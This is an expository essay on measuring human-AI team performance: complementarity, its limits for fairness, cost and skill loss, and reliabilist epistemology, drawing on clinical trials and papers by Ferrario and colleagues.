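*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement without complementarity. The researchers tested 97 physicians, three quarters of whom specialised in kidney disease, on written descriptions of difficult cases. Physicians could list three possible diagnoses, and their answer counted as correct if one of the three was right. The researchers randomly assigned 53 physicians to receive suggestions from GPT-5 after giving a first answer.

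| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 37.2% |
| Physicians with GPT-5's suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The suggestions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but the physicians who saw them still scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. They were rarely misled, as only 1 of 69 correct first answers became incorrect after a wrong suggestion. They fell short because they rejected good advice, correcting only 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5 was right. Going by the published percentages, they would have matched GPT-5 if they had accepted a little over half of the other 93 correct suggestions.

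The physicians with AI were right 25.4% of the time in their first answers, compared with 37.2% for those who never saw the AI. The difference may be because the first group knew they could revise their answers, or it may be partly due to chance. Without the separate unaided group, the researchers would have estimated the benefit at 32 percentage points instead of 20.

The cases were tidy written summaries with a single diagnosis, and physicians in the unaided group had no other resources to consult. GPT-5's lead might be smaller with real patients, whose records are incomplete and contain irrelevant details.

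Changing how people and AI work together may narrow the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) customised GPT-4 to compare its own analysis of a case with the physician's and point out where the two agreed and disagreed. The 70 physicians in the trial scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 82% when they gave their own first. The AI alone scored highest, at 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section, but its lead over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant.

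That is not evidence of a tie, since the AI's score came from only 30 responses. But the gap was much smaller than in the kidney trial. The trials used different models, cases and scoring, so the workflow may not explain the difference. Everett and colleagues also found a flaw in the workflow where physicians answered first. They had told the AI to analyse each case independently, but its answers seemed to be influenced by the physician's, which would make it less able to correct the physician's mistakes.

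### What happens as AI gets stronger

When the AI is the better member, the complementarity gain equals the improvement in the human's accuracy minus the AI's lead over the human:

team − AI = (team − human) − (AI − human)

In the kidney trial, the team scored 20.3 points higher than humans alone and the AI scored 39.9 points higher, so the team finished 19.6 points behind the AI. If the AI becomes one point more accurate, the complementarity gain rises only if the team improves by more than one point. If the team improves by less than that, augmentation increases but the complementarity gain falls.

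A large improvement in the AI can produce a much smaller improvement in the team. In the question-answering experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, GPT-4o alone scored 71% and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, a difference of 32 points. Working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by an average of 24 points, and working with Llama raised it by 16, a difference of only 8. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying correct answers. This helps explain why the weaker model was so useful and why replacing it with a much stronger one added relatively little.

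Measured against Kong and colleagues' higher score for GPT-4o alone, this team performed worse than GPT-4o rather than better. Both analyses still found a large improvement over people alone, because augmentation compares the team with people alone and does not depend on the AI's own score.

Improving the AI can make complementarity more likely if the AI is very weak, because its advice may do more harm than good until it improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes two thresholds in the AI's capability. At the first, the AI becomes good enough to help the human, and at the second, it becomes good enough to do better without the human. Complementarity occurs between the two, so it is possible only if the first threshold is lower than the second. This range narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with the human's.

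The team's win in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* is consistent with this pattern, since the person and the language model scored similarly alone. A much better language model might have helped people more and still ended the team's advantage over the model alone.

For this reason, a hospital that upgrades its AI should not treat the loss of complementarity as a sign that its radiologists have become worse at using it. Suppose the radiologists score 70% alone and 85% with an AI that scores 80%, which is complementarity. With a new AI that scores 95%, they reach 92%, so complementarity is lost. Patients are still better off, because the new team makes 8 errors per hundred scans instead of 15. On accuracy alone, patients would be better off still if the radiologists always deferred to the new AI, which makes only 5.

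## What relative accuracy leaves out

Ferrario and colleagues object that complementarity only compares a team's accuracy with that of its members. A radiologist and an AI system can be more accurate together than either is alone and still be inaccurate, make more errors for some patients, or take more time than the improvement is worth.

### Poor teams that pass and good teams that fail

Suppose a person scores 45% on a set of yes-or-no questions, an AI scores 48%, and the team scores 52%. The team achieves complementarity, although it barely beats a coin toss. Now suppose another person scores 90%, another AI scores 99%, and their team scores 98%. This team makes far fewer errors than the first, but it does not achieve complementarity because the AI alone does better.

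Both results are correct, since complementarity tests only whether the team outperformed its better member. They mislead people who treat complementarity as a measure of overall quality. A hospital can avoid this mistake by also setting a limit on loss, such as 0.05, which only the second team meets.

The standard for a team's accuracy has to suit the task. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), dermatologists diagnosed skin diseases from single photographs, without a list of options. Their leading diagnosis was right only 27% of the time, so a team that scored 52% would be impressive.

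An AI that never makes a mistake has a loss of zero, so no team can outperform it. Complementarity is then impossible, even though a doctor who always accepted the AI's answer would always be right. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that a team can be reliable without achieving complementarity.

A nearly perfect AI leaves very little room for improvement. If it is right on 99 of every 100 yes-or-no cases, a person can correct only one error. Someone who overrides it twice per 100 cases can at best correct that error and introduce another, which leaves accuracy at 99%. Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for the uncommon cases in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. To beat this AI, a doctor would have to recognise such cases and override it almost nowhere else.

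Ferrario and colleagues suggest two ways to change the definition. One is to count a tie as a success. This would let a team that copies a perfect AI pass, but it would also pass a team that copies a mediocre one. The other is to require the team to win by a minimum margin. This excludes trivial gains but does not solve the problem of the perfect AI, although they suggest it would, because no team can beat a perfect AI by any margin.

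Neither change helps the team that scores 98%. A hospital that wanted to accept this team would have to allow a small shortfall:

L(team) ≤ min{L(human), L(AI)} + margin

With a margin of 0.01, the team passes even if it makes twice as many errors as the AI.

Medical researchers use a similar test, called a non-inferiority test, when a new procedure has other advantages. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two people. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for non-inferiority, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Passing such a test can be a good reason to adopt a system. But it shows only that the new arrangement is not much worse than the old one, so calling the result complementarity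 would be misleading.

### How an average can hide a group of patients

Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients belong to one group and 20% to another, and the error rates are as follows:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 10% | 70% | 22% |
| AI alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Team | 10% | 35% | 15% |

The team achieves complementarity, with an error rate of 15% compared with the AI's 20%. Among 1,000 patients, it makes 80 fewer errors than the AI in the larger group, but 30 more in the smaller one.

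Whether the team is bad for the smaller group depends on what the hospital would otherwise use. Compared with the doctor alone, the team halves that group's error rate and leaves the larger group's unchanged. But patients in the smaller group are much worse off with the team than with the AI alone.

The obvious remedy is to calculate the loss for each group separately, but this requires enough cases in the smaller group. With 200 patients, the 95% margin of error around the team's 35% is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 points around its 10% for the other 800 patients.

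Donahue and colleagues prove several results about fairness in a model where the team's loss on each type of case lies between the human's and the AI's. In this model, a team with complementarity cannot improve on the human for every type. If it did, the AI would be better than the human on every type, which rules out complementarity.

In their introduction, Donahue and colleagues state this result more strongly, saying that at least one group does worse with the team than with the human alone. The proof shows only that at least one group does not improve. In the table, the larger group has the same error rate with the team as with the doctor alone, so neither group does worse with the team.

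The types in the model also need not match social groups. Suppose a team makes fewer errors than the doctor on blurred scans and the same number on sharp ones. If some men and some women have blurred scans, the team can reduce errors for both sexes. Complementarity therefore does not require any particular social group to go without a benefit.

Donahue and colleagues also show that a team in this model can achieve complementarity only if the human's or the AI's loss varies across types. Call the difference between a member's highest and lowest loss its gap. When the AI is the better member, the complementarity gain must be smaller than the sum of the human's gap and the AI's gap. In the table, the AI's gap is zero, the doctor's is 60 points, and the gain is 5.

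A team's gap cannot be wider than the larger of its members' gaps if neither member is better than the other on both the team's worst type and its best type. The team in the table meets this condition, because the AI is better for the smaller group and the doctor is better for the larger one. But the guarantee is weak, because it allows a gap of up to 60 points. The team's actual gap is 25 points, which is already much wider than the AI's. When the condition fails, a winning team can be more uneven than either member. In one of the paper's examples, the gap is 0.80 for the human, 0.83 for the AI and about 0.85 for the team, which still has the lowest average loss.

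Checking that an AI is equally accurate for everyone is therefore not enough. Groh and colleagues gave doctors suggestions from an AI whose accuracy was similar across skin tones. On the eight main diseases in the experiment, it raised the accuracy of primary-care physicians' leading diagnoses from 13% to 22%, but it also widened the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin by 5 percentage points. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. The researchers suggest that generalists may know less about which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin, so the AI's suggestions help them less there.

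The AI alone was right 47% of the time, so the physicians achieved augmentation but not complementarity. Both measures have the same problem because each compares averages over all patients.

### Whether the gain is worth its cost

A team may beat both members by a small amount and take a long time to do it. Ferrario and colleagues therefore subtract the cost of working together from the complementarity gain:

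net gain = complementarity gain − λ × cost

The exchange rate λ (lambda) is the smallest reduction in loss that would justify one more unit of cost. If cost is measured in minutes, λ is a reduction in loss per minute. Complementarity counts as efficient when the net gain is positive.

Suppose the team makes 3 fewer errors per hundred cases than its better member, a gain of 0.03 in accuracy, and λ is 0.01 per minute. If the team needs two extra minutes per case, the net gain is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, so the extra time is worthwhile. If it needs four, the net gain is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01, so the extra time outweighs the gain in accuracy.

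A λ of 0.01 per minute means that the hospital will spend up to 100 minutes to prevent one error. At two extra minutes per case, the team spends 200 minutes on a hundred cases and prevents 3 errors, or about 67 minutes per error. At four extra minutes per case, it spends about 133 minutes per error.

The gain and the cost have to cover the same number of cases. Ferrario and colleagues define the cost as a total over the whole dataset, but the gain is usually an average per case. If a hospital subtracted the total minutes for 1,000 cases from an average gain, almost any team would look inefficient. Dividing the total cost by the number of cases avoids this.

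The gain in accuracy and the added staff time also need the same baseline. Suppose a doctor alone has a loss of 0.12 and takes five minutes per case, while the doctor with the AI has a loss of 0.07 and takes seven minutes. The AI alone has a loss of 0.10 and takes almost no staff time. With λ at 0.01 per minute, replacing the doctor alone with the team gives a net improvement of 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Replacing the AI alone with the team gives 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04, because all seven minutes are added staff time. The team is a good choice if the law requires a doctor to decide, but at this exchange rate the AI alone would be better if the law allowed it.

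Ferrario and colleagues calculate the net gain only for teams that achieve complementarity. This leaves out teams that save time without achieving it, such as the readers in the mammography trial. If a team ties with its better member and takes one minute less per case, the same subtraction gives 0 − 0.01 × (−1) = 0.01, which a hospital has good reason to count as an improvement.

An evaluation of a human-AI team should also cover time and effort, and it should measure time instead of asking people to estimate it. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of simple tasks with 1,237 participants, people expected AI help to make them significantly faster, but completion times were no different with it. They reported less effort when they used the AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) likewise found that AI assistance reduced mental effort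 on 17 of 24 tasks. A hospital that measured only time would miss this benefit, and one that relied on its staff's impressions might record time savings that never happened.

### How high the exchange rate should be

Ferrario and colleagues propose three ways to set λ:

- An institution can use an existing policy. If its rule is to add a minute of expert review only when this lowers the loss by at least 0.01, then λ is 0.01 per minute.
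- It can adapt a figure from another field. Health economists already estimate how much a health service should pay for an additional year of healthy life, and a hospital could convert this into the number of missed diagnoses that an hour of staff time should prevent.
- It can consult experts, affected people and oversight bodies, and publish the reasons for the value they choose.

An existing rule is easy to apply but may have no good justification. A figure from health economics is more carefully considered, but converting it requires estimating how much harm an average error does. Consultation is slow, but it gives a say to the patients who bear the errors. Because the choice can decide whether a team counts as efficient, Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to report both λ and how they set it.

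They also remark that λ would be high in high-risk institutions such as hospitals, where interaction is expensive, and lower in training or low-stakes work. This is only half right. Extra time is worth spending if the value of the errors it prevents is greater than the value of the time, which means that:

λ = cost of one minute ÷ cost of one error

The next table applies this to a gain of 0.03, using invented costs.

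| | Cost of a minute | Cost of an error | λ per minute | Time worth spending per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | $3 | $300 | 0.01 | Up to 3 minutes |
| Serious errors | $3 | $30,000 | 0.0001 | Up to 300 minutes |
| Serious errors, costlier staff | $30 | $30,000 | 0.001 | Up to 30 minutes |

Expensive staff time raises λ, but serious errors lower it. Hospitals have both, so their λ could be higher or lower than that of a low-stakes workplace. In the table, even the hospital with the more expensive staff has a lower λ than the workplace with minor errors.

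The remark could still be true of a hospital with a severe staff shortage, where time spent on one patient is taken from another. If a minute would prevent 0.02 errors in the second patient's care, the hospital should not spend it preventing 0.01 errors in the first's. But the shortage, rather than high stakes alone, would then justify a high λ.

### Loss of skill and accountability

Some harms appear only after people have used an AI for months. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for potentially cancerous growths called adenomas. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The patients were different in the two periods and nobody randomised the introduction of AI, so other changes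 may explain some or all of the decline. The study is an early warning that skills may fade, but it does not show that any loss is permanent or occurs in other specialties.

A loss of skill can even make complementarity look better. Suppose a doctor scores 80% alone, the AI 75% and the team 82%, for a gain of 2 percentage points. A year later, the doctor scores 74% alone, the AI still scores 75%, and the team scores 80%. The gain has risen to 5 points, although the team is now less accurate. The occasional checks of unaided performance suggested earlier would reveal this if the hospital compared the results with its doctors' scores from before the AI arrived. Sánchez recommends studying such checks, but notes that nobody yet knows how often they would be needed. The pooled experiments don't show how serious the problem is, because Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates do not cover long-term effects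 on learning or skill, as they acknowledge.

Accountability is harder to express as a number. Two teams can have the same loss even if the doctors in one examine every recommendation and those in the other sign whatever the AI proposes. Sánchez points out that the second team could still satisfy a rule requiring a "human in the loop". Doctors may also face legal risk for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

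Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and to give a better reason than that it came from the AI. Such records help a patient who wants to challenge a decision, but they affect the team's complementarity score only if they also change the team's decisions.

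### Replacing accuracy with another objective

The formula for complementarity also works with objectives other than accuracy. In the example with two groups, the hospital could define the loss as the higher of the two groups' error rates. The doctor's loss is then 70%, the AI's 20% and the team's 35%, so the team no longer achieves complementarity.

Alternatively, the hospital could add a penalty for unequal error rates:

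loss = overall error rate + k × gap between the groups

The AI's loss is 0.20 for any k, because it has no gap. The team's is 0.15 + 0.25k, which is lower only if k is below 0.2. To choose k, the hospital has to decide how many extra errors it would accept to make error rates more equal.

Some developers already design systems for more than accuracy. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) presents a method for sharing medical image analysis between clinicians and AI. The method is designed to be accurate and perform equally well across patient groups while limiting the clinicians' workload.

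In *Enhancing Fairness, Justice and Accuracy of Hybrid Human-AI Decisions*, Daish, Roach and Dix criticise the pursuit of complementarity for encouraging accuracy at the expense of fairness. But they point out that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, so the choice of measure is not obvious. Suppose a parole board considers 100 people from each of two groups, and 60 in the first and 40 in the second would not reoffend. A board that released only those 100 people would make no errors and would free every suitable candidate in both groups. But it would release 60% of one group and 40% of the other, which violates the definition of fairness that requires equal release rates. Daish, Roach and Dix would use such definitions to alert people to possible injustice and leave the final judgment to the person deciding.

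In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Their decisions showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the display than when they decided alone, and the display also improved their task performance. However, it made decisions only marginally fairer than recommendations without it. The researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance and generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment shows how people respond to such warnings, but not whether they can correct a system that is actually biased.

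Changing the objective can therefore account for unequal errors, and for other drawbacks that researchers can measure for the human, the AI and the team. It does not ensure absolute quality, because the team still only has to beat its own members. If the human alone, the AI alone and the team are all unfair, the least unfair of them will still score best, so a hospital still needs a minimum standard. The team also cannot beat a member that already has the best possible score on the new objective.

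Measuring loss of skill requires repeated tests over time, whatever the objective. Accountability is better treated as a requirement than as part of the score. If a hospital included it in the score, a large enough gain in accuracy could make up for having nobody who can answer for a wrong diagnosis. The hospital can instead rule out any arrangement that gives patients nobody to hold responsible, then compare the rest on accuracy and cost.

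## What past complementarity says about the next decision

The patient in the earlier example was told that her wrist was not broken. At her hospital, radiologists using an AI system were right on 90% of last year's scans, more often than either the radiologists or the AI alone. She wants to know how much that result should reassure her if the AI reported a break and the radiologist overruled it.

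Ferrario and colleagues make two criticisms of complementarity that bear on the next decision. The first is that it is post hoc. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate the score, so nobody can calculate it for a scan that is still awaiting a diagnosis. A past result may also stop holding when the AI, the cases or the users change. The second criticism is that complementarity lacks a theory. The score shows that the team did better than the human or the AI alone, but it doesn't explain why that should matter to people who have to act on the team's answers.

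Measuring accuracy, like measuring complementarity, requires knowing the correct answers. When a blood test comes back, nobody knows yet whether it is right about this patient. Doctors use it because it was right about earlier patients whose condition they later confirmed. Ferrario and colleagues accept the comparison with accuracy, so the need for correct answers is not a defect specific to complementarity.

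The criticism that complementarity lacks a theory is partly about when teams outperform their members. Hemmer and colleagues explain complementarity by differences in what people and AI systems know and can do. Ferrario and colleagues object that the underlying model is too general, because it does not describe how a person chooses between their own answer and the AI's. But other models, such as those of Donahue and colleagues and of Kong and colleagues, do make precise predictions about when a team will beat its members. A hospital choosing between a team and an AI also doesn't need a philosophical theory to see why fewer errors matter.

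The criticism is stronger when it concerns the patient, because she has to judge whether to believe the one answer she has rather than choose between arrangements.

### How a past win can lapse

Concept drift occurs when the patterns an AI system learned no longer hold. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, gives the example of systems that forecast product demand well until the covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. Similarly, fraud detectors treated sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious when many honest customers were making them.

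Complementarity can also disappear without anyone getting worse at their job. In the earlier example, the radiologist overruled the AI only for the 20 patients in every hundred on whom the two disagreed and whose records mentioned an old fracture. Suppose a specialist clinic takes over those 20 patients:

| | Correct before, out of 100 | Correct after, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 70 (70%) | 55 (69%) |
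| AI alone | 80 (80%) | 75 (94%) |
| Team | 90 (90%) | 75 (94%) |

The team is more accurate than before, but it is now only as accurate as the AI alone. A hospital that tracked only the team's accuracy would see an improvement and miss that the radiologist no longer adds to the AI's accuracy.

Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about how well complementarity persists after the AI is updated or its users learn. A hospital can check whether its team still outperforms the AI by confirming the diagnoses on recent scans. If the team and the AI give different answers on 20% of scans and the team's true lead is 10 percentage points, the hospital needs about 150 confirmed scans for an 80% chance of detecting the lead. If the true lead is 3 points, it needs about 1,700. A small hospital whose vendor updates the AI every month may never confirm a 3-point lead before the next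 version arrives.

### Estimating who is right on each case

One reply to the post hoc criticism is to predict, for each new case, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. In an approach called learning to defer, developers train an AI on past cases, using people's answers and the correct answers. The AI learns to answer the question and to hand cases that people handle better to a person. In the radiology example, it could learn to hand over the patients with old fractures.

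Campagner and colleagues, who trace deferral to Madras and colleagues, point out that it leaves each case to either the human or the AI alone. It therefore does not cover a doctor who weighs the AI's answer against her own. Campagner and colleagues also cite a proof by De Toni and colleagues that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general, so developers may have to use approximate rules.

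Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, leave the decision to the person and vary the AI's advice instead. They start from evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel confident. An AI trained to be right where people are wrong may often disagree with them at those times, and they may then ignore it when they need it most.

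In their model, people keep their own answer whenever their confidence is above some threshold. Below the threshold, they follow the AI with this probability:

chance of following the AI = 1 − share of confident cases on which the AI disagrees with them

Suppose that on the cases people are unsure about, they are right 50% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI disagrees with them on 30% of the cases they are confident about, they follow it on 70% of the unsure cases and get 71% of all the unsure cases right (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%). If it disagrees on only 10%, they follow it on 90% of the unsure cases and get 77% right.

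Amin and colleagues train two models. The aligned model learns to predict the person's own answer, mainly on cases where people are confident. The complementary model learns to predict the correct answer, mainly on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident, so the choice requires no information about the person's confidence or the correct answer.

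The researchers tested the system on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. They used 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 images to simulate people's answers, and the model above to simulate how people would use the advice. No real person used the AI. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| AI giving the advice | AI alone | Team | Complementarity |
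|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% | No |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% | No |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% | Yes |
| One model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% | Yes |
| Switching between aligned and complementary | 82.6% | 75.1% | No |

Switching produced the most accurate team, but that team scored 7.5 points below the switching system alone. Two less accurate teams achieved complementarity because their AI was weaker.

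The simulated people behaved exactly as the system's designers assumed, so the experiment cannot show that real people would. It also leaves out a possible harm. When the aligned model agrees with a radiologist, it may only be predicting what she already thinks. If she treats that agreement as a second opinion, she counts her own judgment twice. The simulated people could not make this mistake because they never changed a confident answer.

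Deferral and switching can both guide a decision before anyone knows the correct answer, but developers need past cases with known answers to train them. Ferrario and colleagues make the same point about a 2024 method by Alur, Raghavan and Shah. Case-by-case methods make better use of past cases than an average does, but their estimates can also fail if the cases change.

### Judging the process behind the answer

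Ferrario and colleagues reply differently. They accept that complementarity is a fact about the past, and use a theory of knowledge to explain how it can support a belief about a new case.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed this theory, process reliabilism, in 1979. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, Goldman held that whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to hold it. Sight, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, so the beliefs they produce are justified. A belief that comes from wishful thinking or guesswork is unjustified even if it happens to be true, because those processes often lead to false beliefs. Goldman left open how often a process must be right, but it has to be well over half the time.

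Reliability can mean either a record of success or a tendency to succeed. Someone who reads ten scans correctly by guessing has a perfect record but no tendency to be right. Juan Durán, who wrote the 2026 paper with Ferrario and Facchini, prefers the second meaning. On that view, a hospital's past results are evidence of its team's reliability, and the hospital has to infer from them how the team will do on new scans.

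Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism in 2018 to apply Goldman's idea to computer simulations. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to other algorithms, including machine learning. Many of these are so complex that nobody can follow how they reach an output. Durán argues that people can be justified in accepting an output they cannot trace, provided that the algorithm is reliable. Another response is to make the algorithms more transparent.

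Reliability indicators are properties and practices that count as evidence of reliability. Durán compares their use to the way scientists came to rely on microscopes. The laws of optics guided the instrument's construction, researchers knew how to use it, and a scientific community could accept or reject what those researchers reported seeing.

#### From the AI to the team

Earlier work on computational reliabilism addressed when a doctor may accept an AI's output. Ferrario and colleagues ask when someone outside the team, such as a patient, a manager or a regulator, may accept the answer of a doctor who used the AI. They hold that the outsider is justified in accepting the answer if and only if a reliable human-AI interaction produced it.

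The process they evaluate therefore includes the AI, its qualified users and the rules for working together. Each diagnosis is one run of that process. They defend treating a person and a machine as a single process by drawing on theories of distributed cognition, which hold that thinking can be spread across people and tools, as when someone works out a sum on paper.

This change of focus matters because a team can be more or less reliable than its AI. A team can be reliable even if its AI often makes mistakes, for example when the AI's disagreement with a radiologist only triggers a second reading. Untrained users can make a team unreliable even if its AI is excellent.

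Ferrario and colleagues sort the indicators into three families:

- **Performance** covers the team's accuracy, its results for different groups of patients, how well people and the AI correct each other, and how stable all this is. Complementarity belongs here.
- **Scientific standards** cover whether the AI predicts the right thing from suitable data, whether anyone has tested the process under the conditions of use, and whether the balance between missed cases and false alarms suits the field.
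- **Social and institutional practices** cover training, audits, incident reports, control of updates and responsibility for errors.

The network that classified people as criminals from their faces shows why performance is not enough. When its developers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell from about 95% to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result was not just overfitting. But as Durán argues, the network had no concept of criminality and had only learned to separate two sets of photographs. Its accuracy was therefore not a good reason to believe that a particular person was a criminal.

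### What complementarity adds to the evidence

In this account, complementarity is evidence of reliability, but a reliable team may lack it, since a very accurate team can still be less accurate than its AI alone. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee reliability. A team can outperform two poor members and still be poor, and a team with an untrained user may outperform its members for a while without sustaining those results.

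Complementarity therefore counts for more when the gain is large enough to matter, lasts through updates and changes in the cases, and does not take too much time or effort, though later evidence can always outweigh it.

Ferrario and colleagues illustrate this with three cases. In the first, a dermatologist uses an AI to classify skin images as benign or malignant. She checks its uncertainty, discusses surprising results with colleagues and attends regular training. The manufacturer has published studies of the system, and the clinic compares the accuracy of the AI, its doctors and the teams. All three families support the team's answers, and complementarity adds to evidence that is already good.

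Jack, a mathematics student, uses a free chatbot that sometimes invents steps and that nobody has validated for his exercises. He makes it show alternative calculations and checks them against his textbooks, and he and the chatbot regularly correct each other's mistakes. His classmate Lloyd, who forgot to do the homework, asks for the answers. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that the pair's stable complementarity gives Lloyd some reason to accept the answers, although the process as a whole has low reliability.

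Lloyd's reason is weaker than it sounds, because Jack and the chatbot could score higher together than either would alone and still get half the exercises wrong. Lloyd would learn more by asking how many of last week's answers were right.

In the third case, a forensic examiner named Clarice uses a speaker recognition tool to compare robbery calls with police interviews. Clarice and the tool are both accurate and usually agree, so working together brings only small gains. Each extra check delays investigations, and Clarice has to document it well enough to defend it in court. The lab is reliable mainly because of its rules, which include using the tool only on recordings like those in its validation tests, having examiners review one another's work, and testing their skills. The lab has little reason to pursue complementarity, though it welcomes it where it takes little extra work.

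#### What to report

Ferrario and colleagues turn their account into a 14-item reporting checklist. The table groups the items by topic.

| Topic | What to document |
|---|---|
| Scope and validity | Which cases the AI is for, when to refer a case elsewhere, and why the AI's target and data suit the decision |
| People and procedure | Who may use the AI, how they train, how they use its output and how they handle disagreements |
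| Performance | The losses of the human, the AI and the team, overall and for relevant groups |
| Complementarity | Whether it occurs, how large the gain is and how stable it is over time |
| Cost | The time or money the interaction takes, and whether the gain justifies it |
| Uncertainty | When uncertainty triggers human review, and how the team communicates it |
| Updates | Which version is in use, what triggers a new evaluation, and how users learn about changes |
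| Oversight | Who monitors results, audits fairness, handles incidents and takes responsibility |

A completed checklist makes a claim of reliability easier to examine, but a hospital could document everything and still have poor results. The performance figures matter most for detecting poor results.

Ferrario and colleagues also advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because institutions would then optimise a yes-or-no comparison and might neglect everything else. They would have regulators require monitoring, incident reports, records of updates and new tests after important changes. The results from Amin and colleagues show how a complementarity requirement could go wrong. The team that scored 75.1% would fail it, while the teams that scored 70.0% and 70.9% would pass. An institution could also comply by replacing a very accurate AI with a worse one.

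### Which process the record belongs to

Any reliabilist has to decide which process to evaluate, which philosophers call the generality problem. In the radiology example, the team is right on 90% of all scans, but on 75% (15 of 20) of the disputed scans with old fractures and 94% (75 of 80) of the rest. If today's patient has an old fracture and her scan is disputed, it is unclear whether 90% or 75% describes the process behind her diagnosis. A narrower group seems more relevant, but the narrowest possible group contains only her own scan, on which the process is right either 0% or 100% of the time.

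The choice also affects complementarity. On the disputed scans with old fractures, the team does exactly as well as the radiologist alone, and on the rest it does exactly as well as the AI alone. The team therefore achieves complementarity on all the scans together but on neither group separately.

Buijsman raises a related problem for AI. In one experiment, a vision model recognised vehicles in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, and classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Believing the model's classifications is therefore a reliable process if we count only ordinary photographs, but an unreliable one if we count all possible photographs.

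Ferrario and colleagues refer to earlier answers to the generality problem. One, by the philosopher Juan Comesaña, defines the process by the evidence on which a person bases the belief. Buijsman replies that someone who knows only the AI's output has the same kind of evidence every time, so this definition cannot separate easy cases from hard ones. Buijsman would instead measure reliability over inputs similar to the actual one and beliefs with similar content. For the patient, this means asking how often the team has been right when it found no break on scans like hers, though someone still has to decide which scans are similar enough.

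The definition of a human-AI interaction narrows the problem by fixing the task, the AI and the way people use it. The checklist helps further because it includes the intended scope and results by group. In practice, a hospital can use the narrowest group that staff can recognise before they know the diagnosis and that has enough confirmed cases for a stable figure.

### Whether outsiders can see that a process is reliable

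A process can be reliable without anyone knowing it. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfect power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day this power leads him to believe that the president is in New York. On a simple version of reliabilism, the belief is justified, but that seems wrong to many people. The patient is in a similar position if her hospital's team is reliable and she knows nothing about its reliability.

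Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that people who must act responsibly need reasons to think a process is reliable. Patients and most users cannot assess these systems themselves, so they need independent certifiers. The checklist could supply some of what a certifier needs, but few patients could judge it unaided.

Schmidt and Blatt also criticise earlier computational reliabilism for attributing reliability to the computer alone. In their example, a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another. Ferrario and colleagues largely meet this criticism by evaluating people and AI together. But they allow different qualified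 people to take part in the same process, so a hospital should check that results from its experts also hold for its newer staff.

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024), a preprint of a chapter published in 2026, raises three further problems. One is how reliability indicators justify a particular output. A hospital may train its staff well, but it is not obvious how much more credible that makes today's diagnosis. Durán declines to explain what gives an indicator its power to confer reliability. Ferrario and colleagues reply that claims of reliability should rest on many indicators that others can examine and dispute. This guards against relying on one bad indicator but doesn't explain how a good one works. For some indicators, the question can be answered empirically. A hospital, for example, could test whether trained staff make fewer errors than untrained staff.

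Alvarado also argues that judging a system's reliability requires attention to its internal features. Ferrario and colleagues treat knowledge of these features as one source of evidence among several, and often an optional one. Schmidt and Blatt ask for more than this. They want developers to describe to certifiers the system's main parts, its design choices, any expected problems and the steps taken to prevent them. This is far less than full transparency, and it would help a certifier decide where to look for errors.

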